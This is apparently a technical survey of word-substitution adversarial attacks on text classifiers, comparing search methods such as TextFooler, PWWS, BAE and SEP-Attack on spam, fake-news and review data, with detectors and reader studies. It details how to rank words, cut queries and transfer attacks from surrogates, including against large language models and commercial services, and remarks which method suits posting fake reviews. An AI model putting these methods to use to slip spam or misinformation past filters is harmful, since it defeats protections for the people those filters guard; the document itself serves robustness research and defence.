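A hypothetical spam filter shows how badly greedy search can do when returns don't diminish. The filter reacts strongly if an email contains either "loan" or "mortgage", and somewhat less strongly if it contains "urgent". The attacker may replace two words.

| Words replaced | Confidence in "legitimate" |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
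| "loan" | 6% |
| "mortgage" | 6% |
| "urgent" | 20% |
| "urgent" and "loan" | 22% |
| "urgent" and "mortgage" | 21% |
| "loan" and "mortgage" | 85% |

Greedy search replaces "urgent" first and "loan" second, and ends at 22% confidence. It gains 17 points, compared with 80 for the best pair. That is 21% of the best pair's gain, whereas submodularity would guarantee at least 63%. Replacing "mortgage" raises confidence by one point in the original email but by 79 points after "loan" has been replaced. Greedy search would do even worse if replacing only "urgent" gave a confidence closer to 6%.

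Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested whether trained classifiers show diminishing returns, or submodularity. They treated each possible replacement as a separate item and tested 100 texts from each of three collections, using a different classifier for each collection. Only one of the 300 texts had a submodular objective.

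In an attack on BERT's classification of a film review, substituting "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 2.92 millionths on its own and by 4.77 millionths after "cinema" had been substituted. Softmax could produce some of this difference, because near zero, adding to the raw scores multiplies the probabilities. But taking logarithms roughly reverses softmax at such small probabilities, and the increase from "get" is still larger after "cinema", at 0.16 compared with 0.11.

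Liu and colleagues' search can add a replacement, undo one or exchange one for another. In the spam example, it could exchange "urgent" for "mortgage" after greedy search had stopped, and reach 85%. It succeeded more often than greedy search on each of six combinations of classifier and collection, usually by less than one percentage point. The largest margin was on IMDB reviews with BERT, where it succeeded on 94.16% of texts, compared with 91.21% for greedy search, and used about 9% more queries.

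*BeamAttack* (2023) argues that greedy search gets stuck and replaces more words than necessary, and uses a form of beam search instead. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that getting stuck is a minor problem on ordinary reviews, where many different sets of changes will flip the label. Their experiments allowed changes to up to 25% of the words, and a tighter limit would leave fewer ways to recover from a bad first choice.

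They also prove a guarantee that holds without submodularity but weakens the further the objective is from being submodular. To calculate it for one sentence about a film, they had to list every possible altered version, which already reveals the best attack. The guaranteed score was close to 0.5, and their search came close to the best possible score.

### Results on fake news, spam and Yelp

Lei and colleagues tested their attack on the same datasets as Kuleshov and colleagues: news stories labeled real or fake, emails from Trec07p, and Yelp reviews. The figures for the older attack are those Kuleshov and colleagues published for their own classifiers, which had similar accuracy before attack.

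| Classifier and collection | Accuracy before attack | After older attack (up to 50% of words) | After newer attack (up to 20% of words, plus sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fake news | 93.3% | 37.0% | 16.5% |
| LSTM, spam | 99.7% | 39.8% | 31.1% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
| Convolutional, fake news | 93.1% | 71.0% | 35.4% |
| Convolutional, spam | 99.1% | 64.5% | 48.6% |
| Convolutional, Yelp | 93.6% | 39.0% | 23.1% |

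The newer attack did more damage in five of the six cases, with the biggest gap on fake news. The exception was the LSTM on Yelp, where the older attack left accuracy six points lower. The two attacks differ in their search methods, their limits and whether they can rewrite sentences, and they were tested on separately trained classifiers, so the table can't show which of these differences mattered. Yoo and colleagues make the same objection to much of the field, where researchers often change the search method and the replacement rules together.

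A narrower experiment by Lei and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They ran three search methods on the same convolutional networks, replacing at most 20% of the words and rewriting no sentences. One method was the greedy search from Kuleshov and colleagues, and another used only gradients.

| Collection | Greedy search | Gradients alone | Gradient-guided greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 28.4% (1.46 s) | 12.8% (0.21 s) | 45.4% (0.31 s) |
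| Spam | 24.9% (0.33 s) | 3.4% (0.05 s) | 45.3% (0.09 s) |
| Yelp | 45.0% (0.21 s) | 9.1% (0.03 s) | 55.9% (0.05 s) |

The percentages are success rates, with the time taken in brackets. The guided search succeeded most often and took between a fifth and just over a quarter as long as the older greedy search. It's surprising that a search which tries fewer replacements finds more successful attacks, but Lei and colleagues partly explain why. They ran the networks with 5% dropout, which randomly switches off some units, so the same text can get a slightly different score each time. Replacing one word often changes the score by less than this noise, so a search that compares 1,500 scores and keeps the highest will often pick one that was high by chance. Changing five words at once has an effect large enough to stand out from the noise. The older search might do considerably better against a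 classifier without dropout.

Lei and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with altered versions of a fifth of the training texts. Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases, but the gains varied widely. The convolutional network's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 44.4% on Yelp, but only from 35.4% to 40.0% on fake news.

### Five readers

To check that the altered texts kept their meaning, Lei and colleagues showed five people 30 original and 30 altered texts. The readers chose a label for each text, and the majority choice became its label. They also rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a person had written each text.

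| Collection | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, altered | Human-written rating, original | Human-written rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Spam | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals, but their test is too small to support this. If the sixty texts were split evenly between three collections and two versions, each group would have ten, which fits accuracies that are all multiples of 10%. The drop on fake news would then be two stories out of ten, which could easily be chance, though it left readers at the 50% they would get by guessing. The perfect scores on Yelp show only that the changes preserved each review's overall verdict.

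The ratings are even harder to interpret. Readers gave genuine Yelp reviews an average of 1.93, closer to machine-written than human-written. If readers couldn't recognise the originals as human writing, similar ratings for the altered reviews don't show that they missed the changes.

### Two limits with no common unit

Besides the 20% word limit, the newer attack has a limit on the share of sentences it may rewrite, which is 20% for news and Yelp and 60% for spam. A rewritten sentence counts as one sentence toward that limit and adds nothing to the word count, however many of its words change.

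In a text of ten sentences with 20 words each, the limits for news and Yelp let the program rewrite two sentences, or 40 words, and replace another 40 words elsewhere, so up to 80 of the 200 words (40%) could differ. The spam limits let it rewrite six sentences and replace 40 of the remaining 80 words, so up to 160 words (80%) could differ. Paraphrases usually keep some of the original words, so real totals would be lower. Still, the spam limits allow more of the text to change than the older attack's 50% limit, although a 20% limit on word replacements looks much stricter.

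The groomer review's modification count is zero words and one sentence, but turning the old sentence into the new one takes at least six single-word edits, about 3% of a review of just over 200 words. The usual formula for the modification rate gives a very different figure because it compares the two texts position by position. The new sentence is three words shorter, so nearly every later word is in a new position and counts as changed.

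A single cost function would need a price for each type of change, such as

cost = a × (sentences rewritten) + b × (words replaced)

Suppose one attack rewrites two sentences and another replaces 30 words. If each rewritten sentence costs a = 6 and each replaced word costs b = 1, the first attack costs 12 and the second 30. If a is 20 instead, the first costs 40, more than the second. Separate limits on sentences and words don't set the ratio of a to b, so they can't rank two attacks that both stay within them. They also count a four-word sentence the same as a forty-word one.

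The program also tries sentences before words. It starts replacing words only if paraphrasing sentences has failed to reach 0.7, so it may rewrite two sentences in a text whose classification one synonym would have flipped. Rewriting a sentence carries no penalty within the sentence limit, and the attacker can't exceed that limit by changing fewer words.

The effect of adding sentence rewriting can be roughly estimated from the published results. If the success rates for word paraphrasing alone refer to texts that the convolutional networks first labelled correctly, word paraphrasing left accuracy at about 51% on fake news, 54% on spam and 41% on Yelp. With sentence rewriting added, accuracy was 35.4%, 48.6% and 23.1%. Sentence rewriting therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points on fake news and 18 on Yelp, but by only about six on spam, even though the program could rewrite three times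 as large a share of sentences there as on the other two datasets.

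## TextFooler and the attacks built like it

TextFooler is a greedy word-substitution program that keeps replacing words until the label flips or it has no words left to try. Its only limits are on meaning and grammar, so it may change any number or percentage of words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019; conference version at AAAI 2020) offered it as a simple baseline for later attacks to beat. Researchers were still comparing new attacks and defences with it in 2026.

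### From ranking to replacement

TextFooler needs the target classifier's confidence scores but nothing from inside the model. Like Greedy Attack, it begins by testing each word separately, though it deletes the word instead of masking it. Let F_Y(X) be the confidence in the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without the word wᵢ. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is

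I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

If the deletion changes the label to Y′, the score also includes the rise in confidence in Y′:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Y′(X∖wᵢ) − F_Y′(X)]

With only two labels, the brackets are equal, because any confidence one label loses goes to the other. If confidence starts at 80%, a deletion that lowers it to 51% scores 0.29, while one that lowers it to 49% flips the label and scores 0.62. Words whose deletion alone flips the label therefore rank highest.

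The program next drops stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking, although it has already spent a query on each. It goes through the remaining words in order and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its highest value is 1.)
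2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.
4. It queries the target classifier with the texts that are left. If any of them flips the label, the program picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers confidence furthest, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

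Unlike Greedy Attack, TextFooler takes the mildest replacement that works, but only for the last word it changes.

Jin and colleagues write that the sentence check compares each trial text with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the trial text with the current text, which may already contain several replacements. Under the pseudocode version, a text could drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the check.

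In one example, an LSTM labels a review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changes "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the label becomes positive. Three of the 12 words have changed, a modification rate of 25%, which is above the limits in several other attacks.

Researchers calculate TextFooler's modification rate after the attack has run. Jin and colleagues intend the ranking to keep changes few, and stopping once the classifier's prediction changes helps, but the program never compares two attacks by how many words they change. It also never restores a word, so an early replacement stays in the text even if later ones have made it unnecessary.

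### Short reviews and long ones

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five collections. The results for BERT were as follows.

| Collection | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
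| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

IMDB reviews look easiest to attack by modification rate, at 6.1%, but they take more word changes and more queries than short reviews. At that rate, a 215-word IMDB review needs about 13 changes, while a 20-word review at 16.7% needs only about three. These counts are rough, since longer texts may need a smaller share of changes. An IMDB review also takes nearly seven times as many queries as a short one.

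The fake news result also averages over two very different tasks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real stories fake, but much harder to do the reverse. Someone publishing fake news would normally need fake stories labelled real, so the accuracy of 19.3% overstates how vulnerable the classifier is to them.

Requiring replacements to preserve meaning makes an attack harder. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, TextFooler changed fewer words in the short film reviews (14.8%, down from 16.7%), used fewer queries (131, down from 166) and left BERT with 6.2% accuracy. But the replacements got worse. In one review, "expressive" became "diction" instead of "affective". A low modification rate can mean that the attacker used cruder replacements.

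### PWWS and candidates from a language model

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) chooses a replacement for each word before setting the order of the substitutions. Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). It takes candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For names, it also considers the most frequent name of the same type in texts with other labels. When Liu and colleagues ran PWWS on a film review, it changed "Mel Gibson" to "David Gibson".

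For each word wᵢ, the program tries every candidate in the original text and finds the one that lowers confidence most. Call that drop ΔPᵢ. It also replaces the word with a marker for an unknown word and records the resulting drop as the word's saliency, Sᵢ. The word's place in the order depends on

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The program then makes the chosen replacements in descending order of H until the label flips.

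Multiplying by ΔPᵢ deals with a weakness in TextFooler's ranking. A word may strongly affect the classifier's output but have no synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class. TextFooler would rank that word near the top and use queries testing its candidates, while PWWS would rank it near the bottom.

Saliency has little influence on the order in which PWWS replaces words. Within one text, two saliencies can't differ by more than 1, so softmax can't give one word more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. More typical saliencies of 0.3 and 0.1 give weights that differ by 22%. With those weights, if the best synonym for the more salient word lowers confidence by 10 points and the best synonym for the other lowers it by 13, PWWS changes the less salient word first.

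Ren and colleagues define an adversarial example as one whose distance from the original is below a bound, ε, but their program, PWWS, never checks it. Here too, the modification rate is only reported after the attack. On IMDB reviews, PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. On AG's News, it lowered a similar network's accuracy from 90.6% to 56.7% by replacing 16.8%.

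If the number of changes is fixed, replacing words in a poor order makes attacks fail, but without a limit most attacks still succeed by changing more words. Jin and colleagues made TextFooler take words in random order while changing the same share of them. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler used its ranking. Ren and colleagues set no limit, and an attack that took the words of IMDB reviews from left to right still lowered accuracy to 10.0%, but it replaced 15.1% of the words, about four times as many as PWWS.

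Other attacks take their candidates from a language model. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so it can predict words that fit a particular position in a text. BAE, from 2020, hides a word and uses BERT's predictions for the gap as candidates. BERT-Attack, from the same year, leaves the word in place and uses BERT's predictions for its position. The predicted words fit the sentence but may not mean the same as the original. When Singh and colleagues ran BAE on film reviews, it changed "powerful" to "short" in one and "tears" to "greed" in another. After the attack, they measured the percentage of words changed, as Jin and colleagues did for TextFooler.

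An attack that uses a language model to choose replacements can also cap how many words it changes. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Bangla, a language with more than 230 million speakers but few of the synonym databases that English attacks rely on. The attack ranks words by deleting them one at a time and fills the gaps with XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages. It may change at most 20% of the words or word fragments, and the altered text must stay above a set similarity to the original.

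### Queries as a second cost

The number of changes doesn't show how many queries an attack needs, which varies widely between attacks. For a text of n words, TextFooler uses one query for the original text and n to rank the words, then one for each candidate that survives filtering for each word it tries to replace. For a 20-word text with ten surviving candidates per word, TextFooler needs about 20 + 30 = 50 queries if it tries three words. PWWS tests every candidate for every word before it changes anything, so it needs at least 20 + 200 = 220.

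A limit on queries changes which texts are easy to attack. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed TextFooler only 100 queries per text against BERT. The table compares TextFooler's success under that limit with the rates implied by Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures, which come from attacks with no query limit.

| Collection | Success with no query limit | Success with 100 queries |
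|---|---|---|
| MR | 87% | 47.1% |
| AG's News | 87% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 85% | 7.1% |

The two groups trained their classifiers separately and may have used different settings, so small differences mean little, but these are large. The average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so TextFooler would use up its 100 queries before it finished ranking the words. IMDB reviews had the lowest modification rate of the five collections but are the hardest of these four to attack when queries are limited.

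### The same rules with different searches

TextFooler and PWWS test each word's candidate replacements once and never return to that word. To find out what a more thorough search would gain, Liu and colleagues kept the candidate rules of five published attacks but used their own local search, which can undo earlier replacements. They used texts of 10 to 100 words and limited every attack to changing at most 25% of the words, including attacks that originally had no limit.

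Two of the five attacks search with a population of trial texts. One uses a genetic algorithm, and the other uses particle swarm optimization, which moves the texts towards the best ones found so far.

| Attack rules and target | Original search | Success and queries, original search | Success and queries, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's, LSTM on IMDB | Genetic | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
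| Zang's, BERT on SST-2 film reviews | Particle swarm | 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 |
| TextFooler's, BERT on MR | Ranked greedy | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |
| PWWS's, convolutional network on AG's News | Ranked greedy | 74.3%, 75 | 82.6%, 165 |

Liu and colleagues report that local search cut queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight comparisons with population methods. Their figures show a roughly tenfold or greater cut in only three, all on textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On film reviews, local search cut queries by a factor of 1.2 to 4.8.

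Most of the saving in queries doesn't depend on being able to undo changes. On SST-2 reviews with a bidirectional LSTM, the swarm search succeeded on 93.7% of texts with 1,269 queries. A full greedy search, which never undoes a change, succeeded on 93.6% with 257 queries, and local search succeeded on 94.1% with 295. Yoo and colleagues' beam search likewise gained little over greedy search, despite using several times as many queries.

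Local search uses more queries than the ranked searches in TextFooler and PWWS, and it succeeds more often. If the averages include failed attacks, TextFooler's search on the short film reviews uses about 163 queries per success. Local search uses 486 more queries per text and gains 14.4 successes per hundred texts, so each additional success takes about 3,400 queries. Someone with a thousand fake reviews to post would do better to run TextFooler's search and discard the failures, but the extra queries might be worthwhile for someone who needs one particular text to get through.

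Local search also changed fewer words than TextFooler's search on these reviews, 8.6% compared with 10.0%. It did better on both success rate and modification rate, but it needed more queries to do so.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by preparing texts on other classifiers, known as surrogates, and submitting only the finished texts. Plain TextFooler isn't well suited to this. When Jin and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB reviews altered to fool an LSTM, it still classified 87.9% correctly. Liu, Xu and colleagues object that TextFooler goes through a text only once, and that deleting a word alters its context, which distorts the ranking of words.

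SEP-Attack uses four surrogate models (ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network) to attack BERT. It replaces words until the text is further from the original than the final limit allows. It then restores original words one at a time, choosing the restorations that weaken the attack least, until the text is back within the limit. It repeats this with different weights on the surrogates and submits the ten most promising texts to BERT. The attack succeeds if BERT mislabels any of them.

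With those ten queries, SEP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of the MR reviews, 58.8% of the AG's News items and 99.1% of the IMDB reviews. An older method that runs TextFooler on the surrogates succeeded on 19.1%, 12.7% and 37.4%. The query budget doesn't count the surrogates, which the attacker has to train or obtain, or the computing time. Liu, Xu and colleagues report running times of 20.6 seconds for AG's News and 245.4 seconds for Yelp, presumably per text.

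They also attacked three large language models that they used as classifiers.

| Model | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

These models were somewhat harder to fool than BERT, which SEP-Attack fooled on 93.0% of the Yelp reviews. All three date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures give little idea of how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

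Tests on commercial services gave similar results. With ten queries per text, the attack succeeded on 64.1% of Yelp reviews sent to Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% of those sent to Google Cloud. The best rival methods, with 100 queries, reached 59.8% and 37.1%. The test used only 100 reviews, so the Alibaba gap is about four texts.

Singh and colleagues measure words changed, queries and time, and attacks rank differently on each. They compared their genetic algorithm, GAversary, with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradients. All three attacked a convolutional network that classified 76.8% of the MR reviews correctly before any attack.

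| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 | 666 s |
| A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 | 117 s |
| GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 | 66 s |

BAE changed the smallest share of words, A2T used the fewest queries, and GAversary took the least time. BAE is probably slow because it runs BERT on the attacker's own computer to produce candidates, work that a query count doesn't include. A2T saves queries by using gradients, which many attackers can't access. GAversary's advantage in time depends on the target. Against BERT it took 1,547 seconds, slightly longer than BAE and nearly four times as long as A2T.

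The modification rates aren't quite comparable either. GAversary flipped the labels of many reviews that BAE couldn't, and those reviews presumably needed more changes. An attack can therefore have a lower modification rate just because it fails on the harder reviews.

Researchers test detectors on texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to recognise words that another model had swapped into a sentence. The detector masks the five most suspicious words, queries the target classifier before and after masking, and flags the text if confidence in the original label moves by more than about 30 percentage points. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered news items, it caught 97.5% of the items altered by TextFooler and 98.1% of those altered by BAE.

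An older detector flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 69.5% of TextFooler's news items but only 23.0% of BAE's, whose replacements come from a language model and fit their context better. The source of the replacements therefore affects the attacker's risk of detection, even if the number of changes is the same.

Keeping the number of changes low may even increase the risk of detection. Zhu and colleagues point out that attacks often leave a text only just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, so masking a few words can undo them. An attacker who kept replacing words after the label flipped might produce a text harder to detect, but with a higher modification rate. Zhu and colleagues report queries and running time only for the defender, who needs two queries per text and 35.3 seconds for 2,444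 news items.

Ahmed and colleagues used TextFooler and BAE as baselines on five models that classify the sentiment of Bangla texts. Even though the models had already been retrained on altered texts to make them more robust, TextFooler succeeded on 32.1% of texts on average and BAE on 54.2%. The most robust model was MuRIL, trained on Indian languages, where TextFooler succeeded on 20.6% of texts and BAE on 40.2%. The least robust was BanglishBERT, built for Bangla, where the rates were 39.6% and 64.2%.

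Ahmed and colleagues' own word-swap attack, with its 20% limit, succeeded on only 0.2% of texts. They attribute this to the replacement words that XLM-RoBERTa supplies. Retraining may also have contributed, since the same attack had succeeded on 25.6% and 30.5% of texts from two collections against a Bangla model that had not been retrained as a defence. They compare the attacks only by success rate, so it isn't clear whether BAE did better than TextFooler because it chose better words, changed more of them or used more queries.

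*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) also adapts TextFooler's ranking to chat models that give no confidence scores. Obadinma and Zhu prompt a model to give an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Their version of TextFooler deletes each word of the question in turn, ranks the words by how far the stated percentage falls, and then substitutes synonyms. They mainly try to lower the stated confidence and then check whether the answer has changed, whereas Formento and colleagues use stated confidence to change the answer.

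Using a chat model's stated confidence in place of a classifier's score makes the search less predictable. An ordinary classifier has to switch labels once its confidence in the first one falls far enough, but a chat model can state a lower percentage and keep the same answer. Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers, so deleting a word may often leave them unchanged, which gives the attack little information for ranking words.

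Each trial also takes more computation, because the model has to write out a response. One of the prompting methods that Obadinma and Zhu test samples several responses and averages their percentages, which multiplies the computation per trial. They measure efficiency by the number of attack iterations, but an iteration with that method takes far more computation than one that needs only a letter and a percentage.

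## Reader studies: does changing few words preserve the meaning?

Readers in the test of Greedy Attack only had to say whether a long review was positive or negative. Morris and colleagues studied two other attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and asked readers the harder question of whether the changes preserved the original meaning. On average, readers were unsure about TextFooler and leaned towards "no" for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until readers mostly agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and its success rate fell from at least 85% to below 15%.

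### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a search for an altered text x′ that fools the classifier and also meets a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on x and x′. They sort the constraints into four kinds:

- Meaning: x′ means the same as x.
- Grammar: the changes introduce no new errors.
- Overlap: x′ shares enough of its characters or words with x.
- Non-suspicion: x′ doesn't look altered to a reader.

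A limit on the number of changes is an overlap constraint, and meeting it does not guarantee that any of the other three constraints are met. For example, "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" differs from Shakespeare's line by only one letter but is ungrammatical.

Different attackers need different constraints. A plagiarist, for example, has to hand in grammatical sentences. A substitution can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this if the classifier sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English.

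### How people judged the changes

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings of each example from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set an average of 4 as the minimum for an acceptable text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

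Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Their judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the short film reviews averaged 0.91. Morris and colleagues attribute the better results to the question's wording, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Changing few words would then raise the rating, whichever words were changed. Highlighting the differences probably lowers the rating, since it makes the workers notice changes that ordinary readers, who never see the original, may miss.

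In a separate test on short film reviews, workers guessed whether each text was real or computer-altered. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals as altered, for an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% by chance. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before it in half of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

### Stricter thresholds, far fewer successes

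Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but has stricter rules for replacements. To set the first threshold, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words' vectors. The minimum for TextFooler in Morris and colleagues' tests was only 0.5, although Jin and colleagues describe a minimum of 0.7.

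They kept that limit and generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, then had people rate 100 texts at each level. They chose 0.98, where readers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that introduces an error LanguageTool can detect.

| Collection | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
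|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The Yelp texts still fall just short of 4. On the short film reviews, the share of words changed also dropped, from 18.9% to 11.1%, but capping TextFooler at 11.1% wouldn't have had the same effect. TextFooler flipped one review from negative to positive by changing a single word in a short sentence, turning "hardly memorable" into "just memorable".

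The limit on word similarity lowers TFAdjusted's success rate the most. On the short film reviews, removing it raises the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity instead raises the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raises it only to 11.6%.

The grammar check also missed most wrong verb forms when tested. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. They also found that TFAdjusted often swaps a verb for another form of the same verb. Different forms of a word have very similar vectors, so these swaps are more likely to pass a high similarity threshold.

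Strict thresholds exclude harmless replacements too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that people accept some replacements well below the thresholds Morris and colleagues chose. TextFooler flipped the classifier's label on another review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", a change most readers would probably accept. TFAdjusted failed on both that review and the "hardly memorable" one.

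### Nine attacks and 378 readers

In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, both originals and successful adversarial examples from nine attacks. Participants first read each text by itself, labelled it positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning survived.

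| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers labelled 28% of the altered texts wrongly, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, although they were suspicious of most of them. They were less suspicious of BAE's texts, but did little better than guessing at whether a review was positive.

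Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with a range of modification rates, up to 40% of words, and tested whether the rate affected readers' judgments. Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious and their meanings less clear. But the share of words changed did not correlate significantly with how often readers chose the correct label. The lack of correlation is notable because two genetic attacks in the study change at most 20% of the words, and readers labelled 84% and 88% of their texts correctly. Including these attacks should have made low modification rates look safer. However, the study covers only short reviews and one kind of label.

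### Why one changed word matters more than another

In the sentence "The drug is not safe for the children", changing "the" to "these" barely affects the meaning. Changing "not" to "now" reverses the warning, and changing "children" to "adults" makes it a different claim. Each edit adds 1 to the modification count.

Replacing a word that expresses a judgement can also change a text's meaning. The guidelines for a reader test in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) include a text in which one attack replaces "destroy" with "save" and another replaces it with "knock". "Save" sounds more natural than "knock" but reverses the meaning.

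Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the meaning when the word has several senses. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for it, but only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items and found that only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms of another sense of the word. They used software rather than readers to identify the senses, so some of that 75% may still preserve the meaning.

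Names and numbers matter most when the text makes a factual claim. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, report on a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation classifiers. For the fact-checking task, two people compared each of 100 successful adversarial examples per team with its original, and a third settled disagreements. Character similarity in the table is 1 when two texts are identical.

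| Team | Main kind of change | Character similarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.99 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters and word swaps | 0.96 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.94 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 0.97 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word swaps | 0.97 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and deletions | 0.97 | 7% |

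The three attacks that mainly changed words kept about 97% of the characters but rarely the meaning. OpenFact and TextTrojaners had the two best automatic scores in the competition, and SINAI had the worst. The judges had to treat a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning, which counts heavily against word swaps. But the rule is sensible for fact-checking, where changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false.

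Look-alike characters, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l, leave the word readable. When changes are counted in words, one of these edits counts as one change, the same as changing a year. Przybyła and colleagues add that readers may still distrust a message with oddly shaped letters, but their test didn't measure this.

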